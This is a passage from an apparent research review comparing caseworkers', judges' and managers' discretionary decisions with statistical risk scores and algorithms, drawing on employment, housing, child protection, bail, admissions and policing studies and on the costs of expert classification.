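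This assumption largely rules out the private information that might make caseworkers good at the job. Suppose 100 people have identical records. Half have a 60% chance of finding work after a course and a 30% chance after a placement, and for the other half the figures are reversed. A caseworker who can tell the two halves apart sends everyone to the programme that suits them better, and 60 people find work. A researcher who sees only the records finds a 60% employment rate on both programmes and concludes that random allocation would have done as well, when it would have given 45%. The researcher would also expect 60% from a rule that sent all 100 people on the course. The Swiss result is therefore stronger evidence that caseworkers used the recorded facts poorly than that they had no other useful knowledge.

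Lechner and Smith suggest three explanations. Caseworkers may have lacked the skill or knowledge to choose well. They may have had another goal, such as giving the most expensive services to the worst-off clients. Or the federal government may have distorted their choices by requiring each region to fill a minimum number of places on each programme.

Evidence from real allocations is rarer, but Behncke and colleagues describe a Michigan pilot that compared targeted referrals of welfare recipients with random ones. An evaluation suggested that targeting improved employment at a reasonable cost.

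### Predictions that caseworkers ignored

In 2005 the Swiss government tested a targeting tool in 21 employment offices. Behncke and colleagues randomly chose about half of the 283 participating caseworkers to receive its predictions for their clients. The tool used the records of 460,442 earlier jobseekers. Every two weeks it estimated how many months a client would spend in jobs lasting at least three months during the year after starting each type of programme.

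For one jobseeker, the tool predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with computer training and 5.7 with further training in the person's occupation. It predicted 4.1 months with a language course, 3.0 with a subsidised employment programme and 2.7 with a course on job search or personal development. The tool marked the first two options as the best. Caseworkers had a one-hour introduction to the tool and mostly ignored its advice, which they were free to do.

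Caseworkers looked at the predictions for only 37% of jobseekers, and 15% of the caseworkers never looked at any. Excluding Geneva, where hardly anyone used the tool, the caseworker's first choice over the next 90 days matched the tool's top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers. The rate was also 12% in the control group, whose caseworkers could not see the predictions. Counting a match with any of the options marked as best raised the rate to 29% in both groups. Even when caseworkers had looked at a prediction, the researchers found no consistent sign that it changed their choice.

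The caseworkers had not independently reached the same conclusions as the tool. It chose among six to eight options, so choosing at random would have matched its top recommendation in 13% to 17% of cases. Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers trusted their own experience more, or saw the tool as a threat to their independence. Canada had abandoned a similar tool before anyone used it in the field, partly because of concerns about data security and partly because caseworkers feared losing their jobs.

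Few caseworkers followed the Swiss predictions, so the trial could not show whether following them would have helped jobseekers. To find out, Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers to follow the predictions during a pilot.

### Free choice in Amsterdam

Bolhaar, Ketel and van der Klaauw (2020), in *Caseworker's discretion and the effectiveness of welfare-to-work programs*, tested caseworkers' choices without using a statistical tool. They studied people in Amsterdam who began claiming welfare between April 2012 and March 2013 and whom the city expected to find work within six months. The researchers randomly gave each caseworker one of five instructions, which applied to all new clients for three months before the caseworker moved on to another:

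- offer regular counselling
- match the client directly to a vacancy, with a trial period or wage subsidy if necessary
- send the client on an eight-week job-search course
- offer no programme
- choose whatever seems best.

Clients left welfare sooner when caseworkers could choose freely than when caseworkers were told to offer nothing, but free choice was no better than direct matching. Free choice should have produced the best results if caseworkers knew what suited each client. Among people who claimed for at least eight weeks, it shortened time on welfare in the first year by about 3.1 weeks and direct matching by 2.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

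Caseworkers with a free choice largely avoided the worst option, the job-search course, sending only 8% of clients on it. Instructing caseworkers to use the course reduced clients' earnings by about €1,800 over the year compared with offering nothing.

The comparison with direct matching is also less sharp than the instructions suggest, because caseworkers could opt out when an instruction seemed unsuitable and some clients found work before any programme began. Only 50% of clients under the matching instruction were matched with a vacancy, compared with 36% under free choice. Bolhaar and colleagues also found little sign that a programme's effect varied from client to client. If one programme is best for nearly everyone, even a perceptive caseworker can gain little by choosing individually.

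Caseworkers nevertheless believed that clients needed different programmes, and they disagreed about which. The researchers described seven fictional clients, and for each one a substantial number of caseworkers chose something other than the most popular programme. Caseworkers who often used a programme got no better results from it than those who rarely did. The researchers presented their findings at each office, but a later survey found that caseworkers had not shifted towards the more effective programmes.

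### Departures from the algorithm in Sweden

Sweden's employment service uses a profiling algorithm that predicts from 26 facts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months, then recommends either a programme or searching alone. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score behind it. They make the final decision, but need approval for some departures from the recommendation. Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so caseworkers received similar mixes of people, as judges do under rotation.

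Rambjer first tested how well caseworkers identified need. If a caseworker sends the neediest people to programmes, those left to search alone should have a high employment rate. The algorithm's scores show whom it would have left to search alone if it had sent the same share to programmes. Caseworkers had sent some of these people to programmes, so Rambjer used linear extrapolation, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail judges, to estimate the group's employment rate if all of them had searched alone.

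The employment rate among people left to search for work alone was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' selections than it would have been under the algorithm's, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The caseworkers did about 0.5 points better than random selection, and the algorithm did 1.8 points better. The algorithm was only modestly accurate, at 68% by the employment service's own figures, compared with 57% for classifying people at random.

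Total employment fell when caseworkers departed from the recommendation more often. It should have risen if they did worse on this test because they were deliberately giving places to people who might benefit more. Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases on average. By comparing those who did so more and less often, Rambjer estimated that departures at the average rate reduced full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points. The effect at 12 months was smaller and not statistically significant, although total earnings over the year were about 3% lower. People often search less for work while on a programme, and the study would have missed any benefits that took more than a year or so to appear.

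Some departures did rest on good information. When caseworkers rejected a recommendation of job search assistance, they had to give a reason. The table compares the later employment rates of the people they left to search alone with 55.6%, Rambjer's estimate for random selection from all jobseekers:

| Caseworker's reason | Jobseekers | Employment rate compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|
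| Already had some work, or had a job starting soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Had good prospects, in the caseworker's view | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Declined the help | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

A job with a start date is similar to the broken leg in Meehl's example, since a caseworker can check it and it nearly settles whether the jobseeker will find work. The caseworkers' general impressions were also somewhat informative, though much less so. The comparison is rough, because people recommended for this assistance had usually been unemployed for longer than the average jobseeker. In the last row, caseworkers deferred to the jobseeker's wishes, which has little to do with predicting who will find work.

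Caseworkers narrowed the gap between immigrants and natives, mainly by sending more natives to programmes. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, whereas caseworkers sent 15.3% and 12.7%. Departures from the algorithm reduced employment among natives and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants. Rambjer considers the algorithm biased because its gap was larger than the two groups' average job prospects would justify. However, a group's average does not show how many of its members have very poor prospects, so some of the gap that averages don't explain could reflect real need.

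### Housing in St Louis

Caseworkers in St Louis seem to have used their discretion better when they allocated help to homeless households between 2007 and 2014. They had no explicit formula, so Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, looked for simple rules that would reproduce most of the caseworkers' decisions. They used decision trees with at most four questions in a row, and treated the 3,065 of 12,546 assignments that the trees failed to predict as uses of discretion.

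In 688 cases, the trees predicted an emergency shelter but the caseworker chose transitional housing, which is more intensive and generally does more to prevent a return to homelessness. The researchers estimated how much transitional housing would reduce each household's chance of becoming homeless again. The average reduction for the 688 was larger than for random groups of the same size drawn from all households for which the trees predicted a shelter. In another 749 cases, the trees predicted transitional housing but the caseworker chose a shelter, and the estimated loss to those households was no larger than random selection would produce.

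This result is more encouraging than the Swiss one, but it has a similar weakness. The benefits were estimated from a model of past records, not from an experiment. If caseworkers gave transitional housing to households they could see were likely to cope, the estimates would include those households' success as a benefit of the housing.

The study also did not compare officials' decisions with a statistical rule designed to maximise benefit, which would be harder to beat than random selection. A more complex model predicted who would receive transitional housing with an AUC of 0.94, compared with an average of 0.87 for the simple trees. Many of the apparent exceptions therefore followed regular patterns in the records, which a more detailed rule could copy.

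### Sharing out cases in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency provides evidence from a randomised experiment, though its managers allocate work among staff rather than services among the public. In 2023 the agency had a backlog of cases against firms. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes how an algorithm drew up a list of cases for every legal analyst. For a randomly chosen group, the agency erased the lists and asked managers to share out the cases as they saw fit. In the final sample, managers assigned cases to 39 analysts and the algorithm assigned cases to 56.

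By the end of the year, the managers' group had completed 44.1% of its cases and the algorithm's group 37.8%. After adjusting for differences between sectors, cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. The evidence is only suggestive. If the algorithm had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and with an adjustment for sector alone the estimate is 4.3 points and far from statistically significant. The researchers found no difference in fines or appeals, so the managers' group does not appear to have completed more cases by working carelessly.

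Managers seem to have done better by matching difficult cases to suitable analysts. In the managers' group, analysts with more than about five years' experience of legal analysis were 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case. In the algorithm's group, the difference was 3 points. Most of the algorithm's disadvantage came from complex cases.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute this to knowledge that managers had gained from working with their analysts, such as who wrote well or was reliable under pressure. But they measured this knowledge by the analysts' years of experience, which the agency had on file. The algorithm did not use experience, and could not have used it for the 34 analysts who had not yet been hired when it ran. It also had to even out workloads. An algorithm that used each analyst's experience might have matched the managers' results. The managers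 may also have chosen more carefully than usual, because the experiment left them with fewer analysts to consider.

The experiment also tested a gentler use of the algorithm, in which some cases came with a suggested completion date. These dates raised the share of cases completed on time by about 4 percentage points, mainly among cases that managers had assigned.

### Goals, feedback and knowledge

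Three differences may explain why discretion did better in Peru and St Louis than in the employment offices, although no study has varied them one at a time. The first is whether officials were pursuing the outcome that the study measured. In Peru, managers were trying to finish cases before a deadline, which was also the algorithm's objective and the outcome the researchers measured. In St Louis, funders often judged agencies by whether households stayed out of homelessness, which the study also measured.

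Swiss caseworkers had more varied aims. In a survey cited by Behncke and colleagues, about 40% said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation, 35% chose lasting work and 25% chose finding work quickly. Swiss law puts heavy weight on finding work quickly and none on personal wellbeing. A caseworker who sends an anxious client on a confidence-building course may achieve their aim and still look incompetent in a study of employment rates. Different aims are a less convincing defence in Sweden, where departures made the allocation worse for both need and employment, but that study did not measure wellbeing either.

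Officials also differ in how much feedback they get. A manager in Peru works with the same analysts every day and can see within months which cases they have finished. A Swiss caseworker usually learns whether a client has left for a job, but often not whether the job lasted, since a client who loses it may register at another office. In Sweden, a caseworker at a central office assigns someone to a programme, and a local office then takes over. One caseworker has too few past clients to estimate how a client would have done on a different programme, but a large database can help. Yet information about results is not always enough. The Amsterdam caseworkers kept their old preferences after learning which programmes worked.

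Finally, an allocator needs information that helps predict the benefit of each choice, not only familiarity with the person. Amsterdam's caseworkers were in touch with their clients about once a month and could learn a great deal about them, but they also needed to know how each programme would affect that kind of client. Peru's managers had an easier judgement to make, because someone who has handled complex cases for years is likely to finish the next one sooner.

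Caseworkers may also know how many places are free, which a rule about individual households can leave out. Using records from St Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found in their 2026 paper that caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of a type of housing when people had recently moved out of it. Their model shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a caseworker has two weeks left and can make only one exception. In half of all weeks an exception would achieve nothing, and in the rest it would reduce a household's chance of becoming homeless again by 20 percentage points on average. Saving the exception for the second week would therefore reduce that chance by an average of 10 points, so the caseworker should use it in the first week only if the reduction would be larger. When more places open up, a smaller reduction is enough, so a household that goes to a shelter one week might rightly get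 transitional housing the next.

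## Field trials that give officers a risk score

Caseworkers in the Swiss trial ignored the predictions, so the trial could not show whether a prediction leads to better decisions. Researchers have since tested risk scores in child protection, a bail court and college admissions. In the simplest design, they show the officer a score in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. The two sets of cases are otherwise alike, so any difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance must come from the score.

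A trial that gives officers a risk score does not show whether the score should decide alone. Suppose officers are right in 60% of cases by themselves and 65% with the score. The trial is a success, even if the score alone would have been right in 70%. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Even a score that is more accurate than officers changes nothing if they disregard it. In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the evidence from courts and conclude that scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

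Few trials include a third group in which the score alone determines the decision, often because the law requires a person to make it. Researchers therefore have to use the other two groups to estimate what the third group's results would have been.

### A score for child protection teams

The most encouraging trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) followed 4,681 children whom callers had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports and chose about 30% of the children for an investigation.

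The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The predicted chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model had an AUC of 0.76. Most of its predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection, and it used nothing from the new report. Workers could already look up nearly all this history, but they had only minutes to do it.

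Grimon and Mills randomised households, and a family that was reported again stayed in the same group. After reading the report aloud, the team looked up the family on a screen that showed a score for only one of the two groups. Workers did not have to consult the score, but their notes record it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The investigators who later visited families did not see the score.

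The main measure of harm was an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score. Their injury admissions were 21% lower, at about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. About 0.6% of them were among the worst-harmed 1% of the whole sample, compared with 1.5% of the other children.

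The evidence for these effects is fairly good but not conclusive. The reduction in the index only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the reduction in injuries just missed it. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. A simple count of visits fell by 13% (p = 0.10). The result for the worst-harmed children is much stronger statistically, but it was not in the original plan either. The trial found no clear change in how often callers reported children again or how often children entered foster care.

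A temporary fault prevented the team from seeing the score for 11% of the children in the score group. Those children fared about the same as children in the group without scores, which supports the main result.

### Why harm fell without more high-score investigations

Teams with the score did not investigate more children overall, or more of those with high scores. In both groups, a child with a score of 20 was about as likely to get a visit as a child with a score of 1. Among children with the same score, the teams that had the score must have chosen different children to investigate than the teams without it.

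To test this, Grimon and Mills looked at the children teams decided not to investigate. Since nobody visited these children, later harm to them should reflect how well the team had chosen. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the score group, although this difference was just short of statistical significance. Among children who were visited, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the score group and 6% of the other group. Both results suggest that teams with the score were better at identifying children in danger.

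A high score also doesn't mean that another investigation will help, just as a jobseeker at high risk won't necessarily benefit from a programme. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year. Under state law, teams must also investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and should not investigate a family with a long history if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect.

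Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and so let workers concentrate on the new report. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This explanation is plausible, but the notes vary in quality. Seeing any number might also have reminded teams to think about the family's past.

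The effects on racial disparities are less certain. When officers did not have the score, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. When officers had it, the rates were about the same. But the sample contained only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

Girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had more harm-related hospital visits than other children. The score appeared to reduce these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a software command.

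### Estimating automatic decisions

To estimate how the score would have done alone, Grimon and Mills imagined a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They applied it to the group whose teams had seen no scores, and filled in the missing outcomes with assumptions that favoured the rule:

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the recorded outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
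| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit of a visit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded outcome |

Grimon and Mills repeated the calculation for a range of possible benefits. Workers with the score did slightly better than the rule unless a visit had an implausibly large benefit, in which case the two were about equal. Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score would outperform automation. The comparison's assumptions disadvantage the workers, since some children whom the rule would leave alone probably benefited from a visit. However, the difference was not statistically significant, so the rule might have done just as well.

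The rule was also a weak benchmark because it ignored the allegation that had prompted the call, which no agency could lawfully do. A model that could use the information in the report might do better.

A county could instead keep its teams and require an investigation at the highest scores. When teams could not see the score, the children who scored 20 and whom they did not investigate had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a requirement might have helped those children. For teams that could see the score, the difference was only 0.1 standard deviations. Those teams had apparently already found most of the endangered children whom a requirement would have caught.

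### Other child protection agencies

Another Colorado county, Douglas, ran a trial of a similar tool. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 team meetings from that trial, covering 207 reports, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). Only some of the teams had the score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said it put too much weight on the family's past or lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

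This need not conflict with the larger trial, where the score seems to have helped teams even though they did not follow it. Transcripts can show a team changing its mind, but not what it would have discussed without the score. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when workers were still getting used to it. Grimon and Mills report that discussions in the Douglas trial were slightly shorter with the tool and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial was too small to measure effects on children.

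*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large western US county where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Seeing the score reduced investigations of low-risk children and moved some cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment, but these effects were small and faded with time. The study is weaker than a randomised trial, partly because the county's records from before the tool did not show which meetings were in the morning. This makes it hard to adjust for any earlier difference between morning and afternoon teams.

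The best-known tool of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using it in August 2016 to decide which reports of neglect to investigate. It also gives scores from 1 to 20, but its recommendation is firmer. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, staff must investigate unless a supervisor approves otherwise.

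*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared nearly 80,000 reports from before and after the change. Before it, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children. Afterwards this gap shrank by 3.3 points. It shrank most, by 6 points, among the highest scores, where the default usually applied. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction among high-scoring families lasted. Staff decisions also became more alike, and fewer staff showed very large racial gaps.

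The racial gap in removals from home within three months roughly halved. To check whether this was part of a wider trend, Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports of abuse as a comparison group, because state law already required every such report to be investigated. The estimated reduction in the gap was 1.7 points, just short of conventional significance.

Rittenhouse and colleagues checked whether the gaps had narrowed because staff were missing more Black children in danger. They counted cases that staff chose not to investigate but where a child entered foster care within six months. These cases fell by 11% for Black children and 22% for White children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups.

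The county introduced the tool everywhere at once, so some other change at the time could have contributed to the results. Foster care is also a less independent measure than hospital visits, because the agency helps decide who enters it. Vaithianathan, an author of both this study and the one on morning meetings, leads work on developing such tools. The results from Allegheny are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a trial.

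### A score for a bail judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person, but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial and its early results. The score uses age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge could ignore the recommendation. The judge also had a police officer's account of the incident and sometimes details of the person's job and family.

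The early data cover 1,891 people, each followed for a year:

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily have produced each of these differences. But the judge could have made better choices about whom to release even if the totals were similar. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore used slightly updated data to compare the judge's errors. An error here is releasing someone who goes on to offend, or setting cash bail for someone who would not have offended if released on a promise.

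The selective labels problem means nobody can count the second kind of error directly. Randomisation gets around this because about the same share of people in each group would have offended if released on a promise. So if the judge with the score releases ten fewer future offenders per 1,000 people, that judge must be setting bail for ten more of them. The same reasoning applies to people who would not have offended, which lets researchers work out the difference in errors from the released people alone.

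In the early data, 22.4% of all defendants were released and then committed a crime when the judge had no score, compared with 21.3% when the judge had one. The share released who did not commit a crime was 52.4% without the score and 53.1% with it. The judge therefore made about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 people with the score (1.1 + 0.7, with the difference due to rounding). The same calculation for missed court dates gives 0.8 more errors. The margin of error on each figure is about ±7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement, but a trial this small could have missed a useful one.

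They also estimated how the recommendation would have done without a judge. The judge went against it in just over 30% of cases, usually by releasing someone when the recommendation was cash bail. The records show how those people behaved after release. For the rarer cases where the judge set bail against the recommendation, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated results for every possibility, from all of these people offending to none of them. The recommendation alone did worse than the judge, mainly because following it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model's decisions were also worse, but the 2025 paper does not test current models.

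This result seems to conflict with the estimate that 90% of bail judges in another city did worse than an algorithm. But that study set the algorithm's cut-off so that it released as many people as each judge did, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as it stood, with a cut-off harsher than the judge's. An algorithm can rank people well by risk and still recommend bail too often if its cut-off is too harsh. Imai and colleagues had already found the recommendations too severe unless the county considers new crimes very harmful. Grimon and Mills also note that the trial evaluated only one judge, who may have been better than most.

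### Two scores for the same applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested whether the particular score admissions officers see sways their judgement. "Uncertainty" here means that two equally good models can score the same person differently. The officers saw a single score, with no indication of how uncertain it was.

The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Lee and colleagues built two models that predicted admission about equally well but were trained on data from slightly different past years. Both scored applicants from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for 73% of applicants. Officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, alongside the essays, grades and other materials.

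Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. It also did not grow steadily as the models disagreed more, which suggests that officers were not simply following the score.

Lee and colleagues say their data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But so few applicants get in that a one-percentage-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment also had no group without a score, so it does not show whether the score was useful. Officers may have ignored it, or they may have used it but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same.

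### Why the results differ from those on overrides

US probation officers made forecasts worse when they overrode their risk score, yet the Colorado teams seem to have reduced harm while paying little attention to their score's ranking. One reason for the difference is probably that the Colorado score left out the new report, so the teams always had important information that it lacked. Probation officers, by contrast, often changed a score because of facts it already counted. The Colorado teams also knew that their score only summarised the past.

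Allegheny provides some evidence that staff can use risk scores well. For a time, a technical fault gave them some incorrect scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and others found staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong.

How well officers appear to perform also depends on the outcome used to judge them. Researchers judged probation officers by re-arrests, the outcome that the officers' risk score predicts. If Grimon and Mills had judged the Colorado teams by how well their choices predicted foster care, the teams would have looked poor, because they investigated low-scoring children about as often as high-scoring ones. Haim and Vaithianathan made that comparison in their county and found that the score predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did. Hospital visits are closer than foster care to what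 the teams were trying to prevent, and they also reflect whether an investigation helped.

Group discussion may also have contributed. Probation officers and judges mostly decide alone, whereas every Colorado team had to reach a unanimous decision, which may cancel out individual quirks much as averaging does. But Grimon and Mills found no clear evidence that larger teams reduced harm more, and they did not assign team sizes at random. The Douglas County teams also discussed every case, yet the score rarely changed their decisions.

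## What expert classification costs

An agency that relies on expert classification pays for officers' time and training, for the consequences of wrong categories, and for extra raters if it wants consistent results. Statistical rules also have costs. A fifteen-minute discussion among five social workers, like some of those in the Colorado trial, uses 75 minutes of staff time before anyone visits the family. Studies of officers' accuracy seldom measure or price staff time, so there is little direct evidence on cost, and most estimates have to combine figures from different sources.

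### Officers' time

The Dutch probation assessment described earlier took four to five hours, including an interview. At 4.5 hours each, 1,000 assessments take 4,500 hours, the work of nearly three full-time staff if each works 1,600 hours a year. That assessment already used a structured tool, so a formula saves little time if an officer still has to interview the person and fill in the form. It saves much more time when a computer takes the facts from existing records.

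Training adds to the cost. A two-day course for 1,000 officers takes 2,000 working days, and agencies also pay for refresher courses and checks on scoring.

The most direct cost estimate comes from Minnesota, where prison caseworkers scored a risk tool by hand until the state automated it in November 2016. Duwe and Rocque (2017), in *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment on Reliability, Predictive Validity*, estimated that each dollar spent on automation would save at least $4.35 of staff time in the first year and up to $21.74 after five years. The Bureau of Justice Assistance puts the five-year savings at $2.8 million. These figures imply that the project cost about $130,000 and would save about $560,000 a year.

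These were forecasts, published three months after the change, and Duwe works for the department that built the tool. The five-year return is five times the first-year return, so the calculation seems to leave out upkeep. Automation can also cost much more. The Oregon Department of Corrections' *WRNA Assessments Automation Project* (2020) estimates that computerising one assessment for women took 8,000 hours and $735,000. At that price, Minnesota would have needed about 16 months of savings to cover the cost.

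### Wrong categories

A person's category often determines how much time staff spend on them. Barrow and Matthews (2026) describe new "supervision packages" in probation that allocate staff contact according to risk, assessed using both statistical tools and professional judgement. Someone graded too high will receive visits that another person needed more.

The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025) puts the cost of probation in England and Wales at £1.45 billion in 2023–24. The service supervised 241,540 people in March 2025, so the cost was about £6,000 per person. This figure is rough because the dates differ and the service also does other work, such as writing court reports. The cost of a wrong grade depends on the difference in cost between supervision levels, which the average doesn't show. If high-risk supervision cost £3,000 a year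 more per person than medium-risk supervision, wrongly moving 100 people from medium to high risk would cost £300,000 a year.

More money may not solve the problem quickly. In March 2025 the service had 5,636 probation officers, about 1,500 (21%) below its target. In US federal probation, officers moved about 27,000 people to a higher level than their score indicated. Spending ten extra hours on each person would have taken 270,000 hours.

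When an officer misses a dangerous person, most of the harm falls on the victim and is hard to express in money. An agency can still ask how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify a particular way of grading. In the 2013 test of Durham's HART model, the high grades included 931 serious offenders and 1,821 false alarms. Using HART was therefore better than grading nobody high if a miss was at least about twice as bad as a false alarm (1,821 / 931). Grading everyone high would have caught the other 834 serious offenders but added 11,296 false alarms, which would be worthwhile only if a miss was at least 13.5 times as bad.

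Inconsistent scoring produces both missed offenders and false alarms. Duwe and Rocque projected that less consistent hand scoring would lead to 1,000 or more errors a year. The Bureau of Justice Assistance adds roughly another 1,000 for using a simple count of risk factors instead of the best machine learning method, and concludes that changing both could avoid at least 2,000 errors. Adding the two figures assumes that the improvements don't overlap and that both kinds of error are equally serious.

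### Paying for consistency

The formula used earlier for averaging raters of intelligence reports is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. It follows from splitting the variation in one rater's scores into a share r, which reflects differences between cases that raters agree on, and the other 1 − r, which is noise. Averaging k independent raters keeps the first part and divides the noise by k:

reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r) / k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

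The table applies this to a caseload of 1,000 when r is 0.4. The third column assumes that each rater spends an hour reading a file, and the fourth that each carries out a full 4.5-hour assessment:

| Raters per case | Reliability | Hours, reading files | Hours, full assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3,000 | 13,500 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 6,000 | 27,000 |
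| 14 | 0.90 | 14,000 | 63,000 |

Going from one full assessment to six would take 22,500 extra hours, or about 14 more full-time staff. Raters could save time by sharing one recorded interview, but they would all miss anything the interviewer didn't ask about.

Each extra rater also improves accuracy by less than the one before. Accuracy equals what perfectly consistent officers would achieve, multiplied by the square root of reliability. If perfectly consistent officers would have an accuracy of 0.50, one officer with a reliability of 0.4 has an accuracy of 0.32, three such officers have 0.41 and six have 0.45. When raters work from files, going from one officer to three takes 2,000 extra hours and adds 0.09, while going from three to six takes another 3,000 hours and adds 0.04. A formula that applied the same weights to the same recorded facts would reach 0.50 straight away.

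An agency could save money by using extra raters only for scores close to a cut-off. If it had 1,000 files and a fifth of them scored that close, reading every file once and the close ones five more times would take 2,000 hours at an hour per reading, compared with 6,000 hours for reading every file six times. But when a single rating has a reliability of only 0.4, some people whose first score is far from the cut-off will also be in the wrong category.

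### Simple and complex models

*Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) compared a cheap model with an expensive one for classifying a police department's own staff. It used records on the 12,000 to 13,000 police in Chicago each year from 2010 to 2018 to predict who would commit misconduct on duty in the next two years, as shown by a complaint that investigators upheld. Investigators upheld such a complaint against only 1.9% of officers.

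The simple method ranked police officers by how many complaints they had received in the past two years, whether or not investigators had upheld them. Flagging the top 5% caught 16.4% of those who went on to commit misconduct. A machine learning model caught 22.2% using 800 facts, but most of the detailed data added little, since a version with 30 simple facts caught 21.0%.

Stoddard and colleagues estimate that the complaint ranking would cost about $500,000 to set up and the machine learning model up to $5 million. These are their own judgements, based on work with government agencies, and the second is an upper limit. The table shows what Chicago would save each year by using either model, instead of chance, to choose whom to send for extra training:

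| Share of police flagged | Complaint ranking | Machine learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $337,000 | $414,000 | $77,000 |
| 2% | $552,000 | $638,000 | $86,000 |
| 5% | $883,000 | $1,036,000 | $153,000 |

The complaint ranking would pay for itself within a year if the department flagged 2% of its officers, and within two years if it flagged 1%. Machine learning would save about $5.2 million over five years if the department flagged 5%, barely more than its highest estimated cost. It is more fairly compared with the complaint ranking, which could cost $4.5 million less. At the 5% level, machine learning's extra savings would take 29 years to cover that difference.

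The savings assume that training cuts misconduct by 20%, so they would halve if it cut misconduct by 10%. They cover investigations, legal defence and payouts, but not the harm to victims. Counting that harm might justify paying for the better model. The savings are also measured against choosing officers at random, which is an easy standard to beat. When Stoddard and colleagues instead compared the complaint ranking with choosing the officers who had the most upheld complaints, its annual saving at the 2% level fell from $552,000 to $285,000. The ranking would still pay for itself within two years.

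A small department pays about as much to build a model as a large one. If savings were proportional to size, a department a tenth the size of Chicago's would save about $55,000 a year at the 2% level and need nine years to recover $500,000. Several similar cities could share the cost of one machine learning model, if it worked equally well in all of them.

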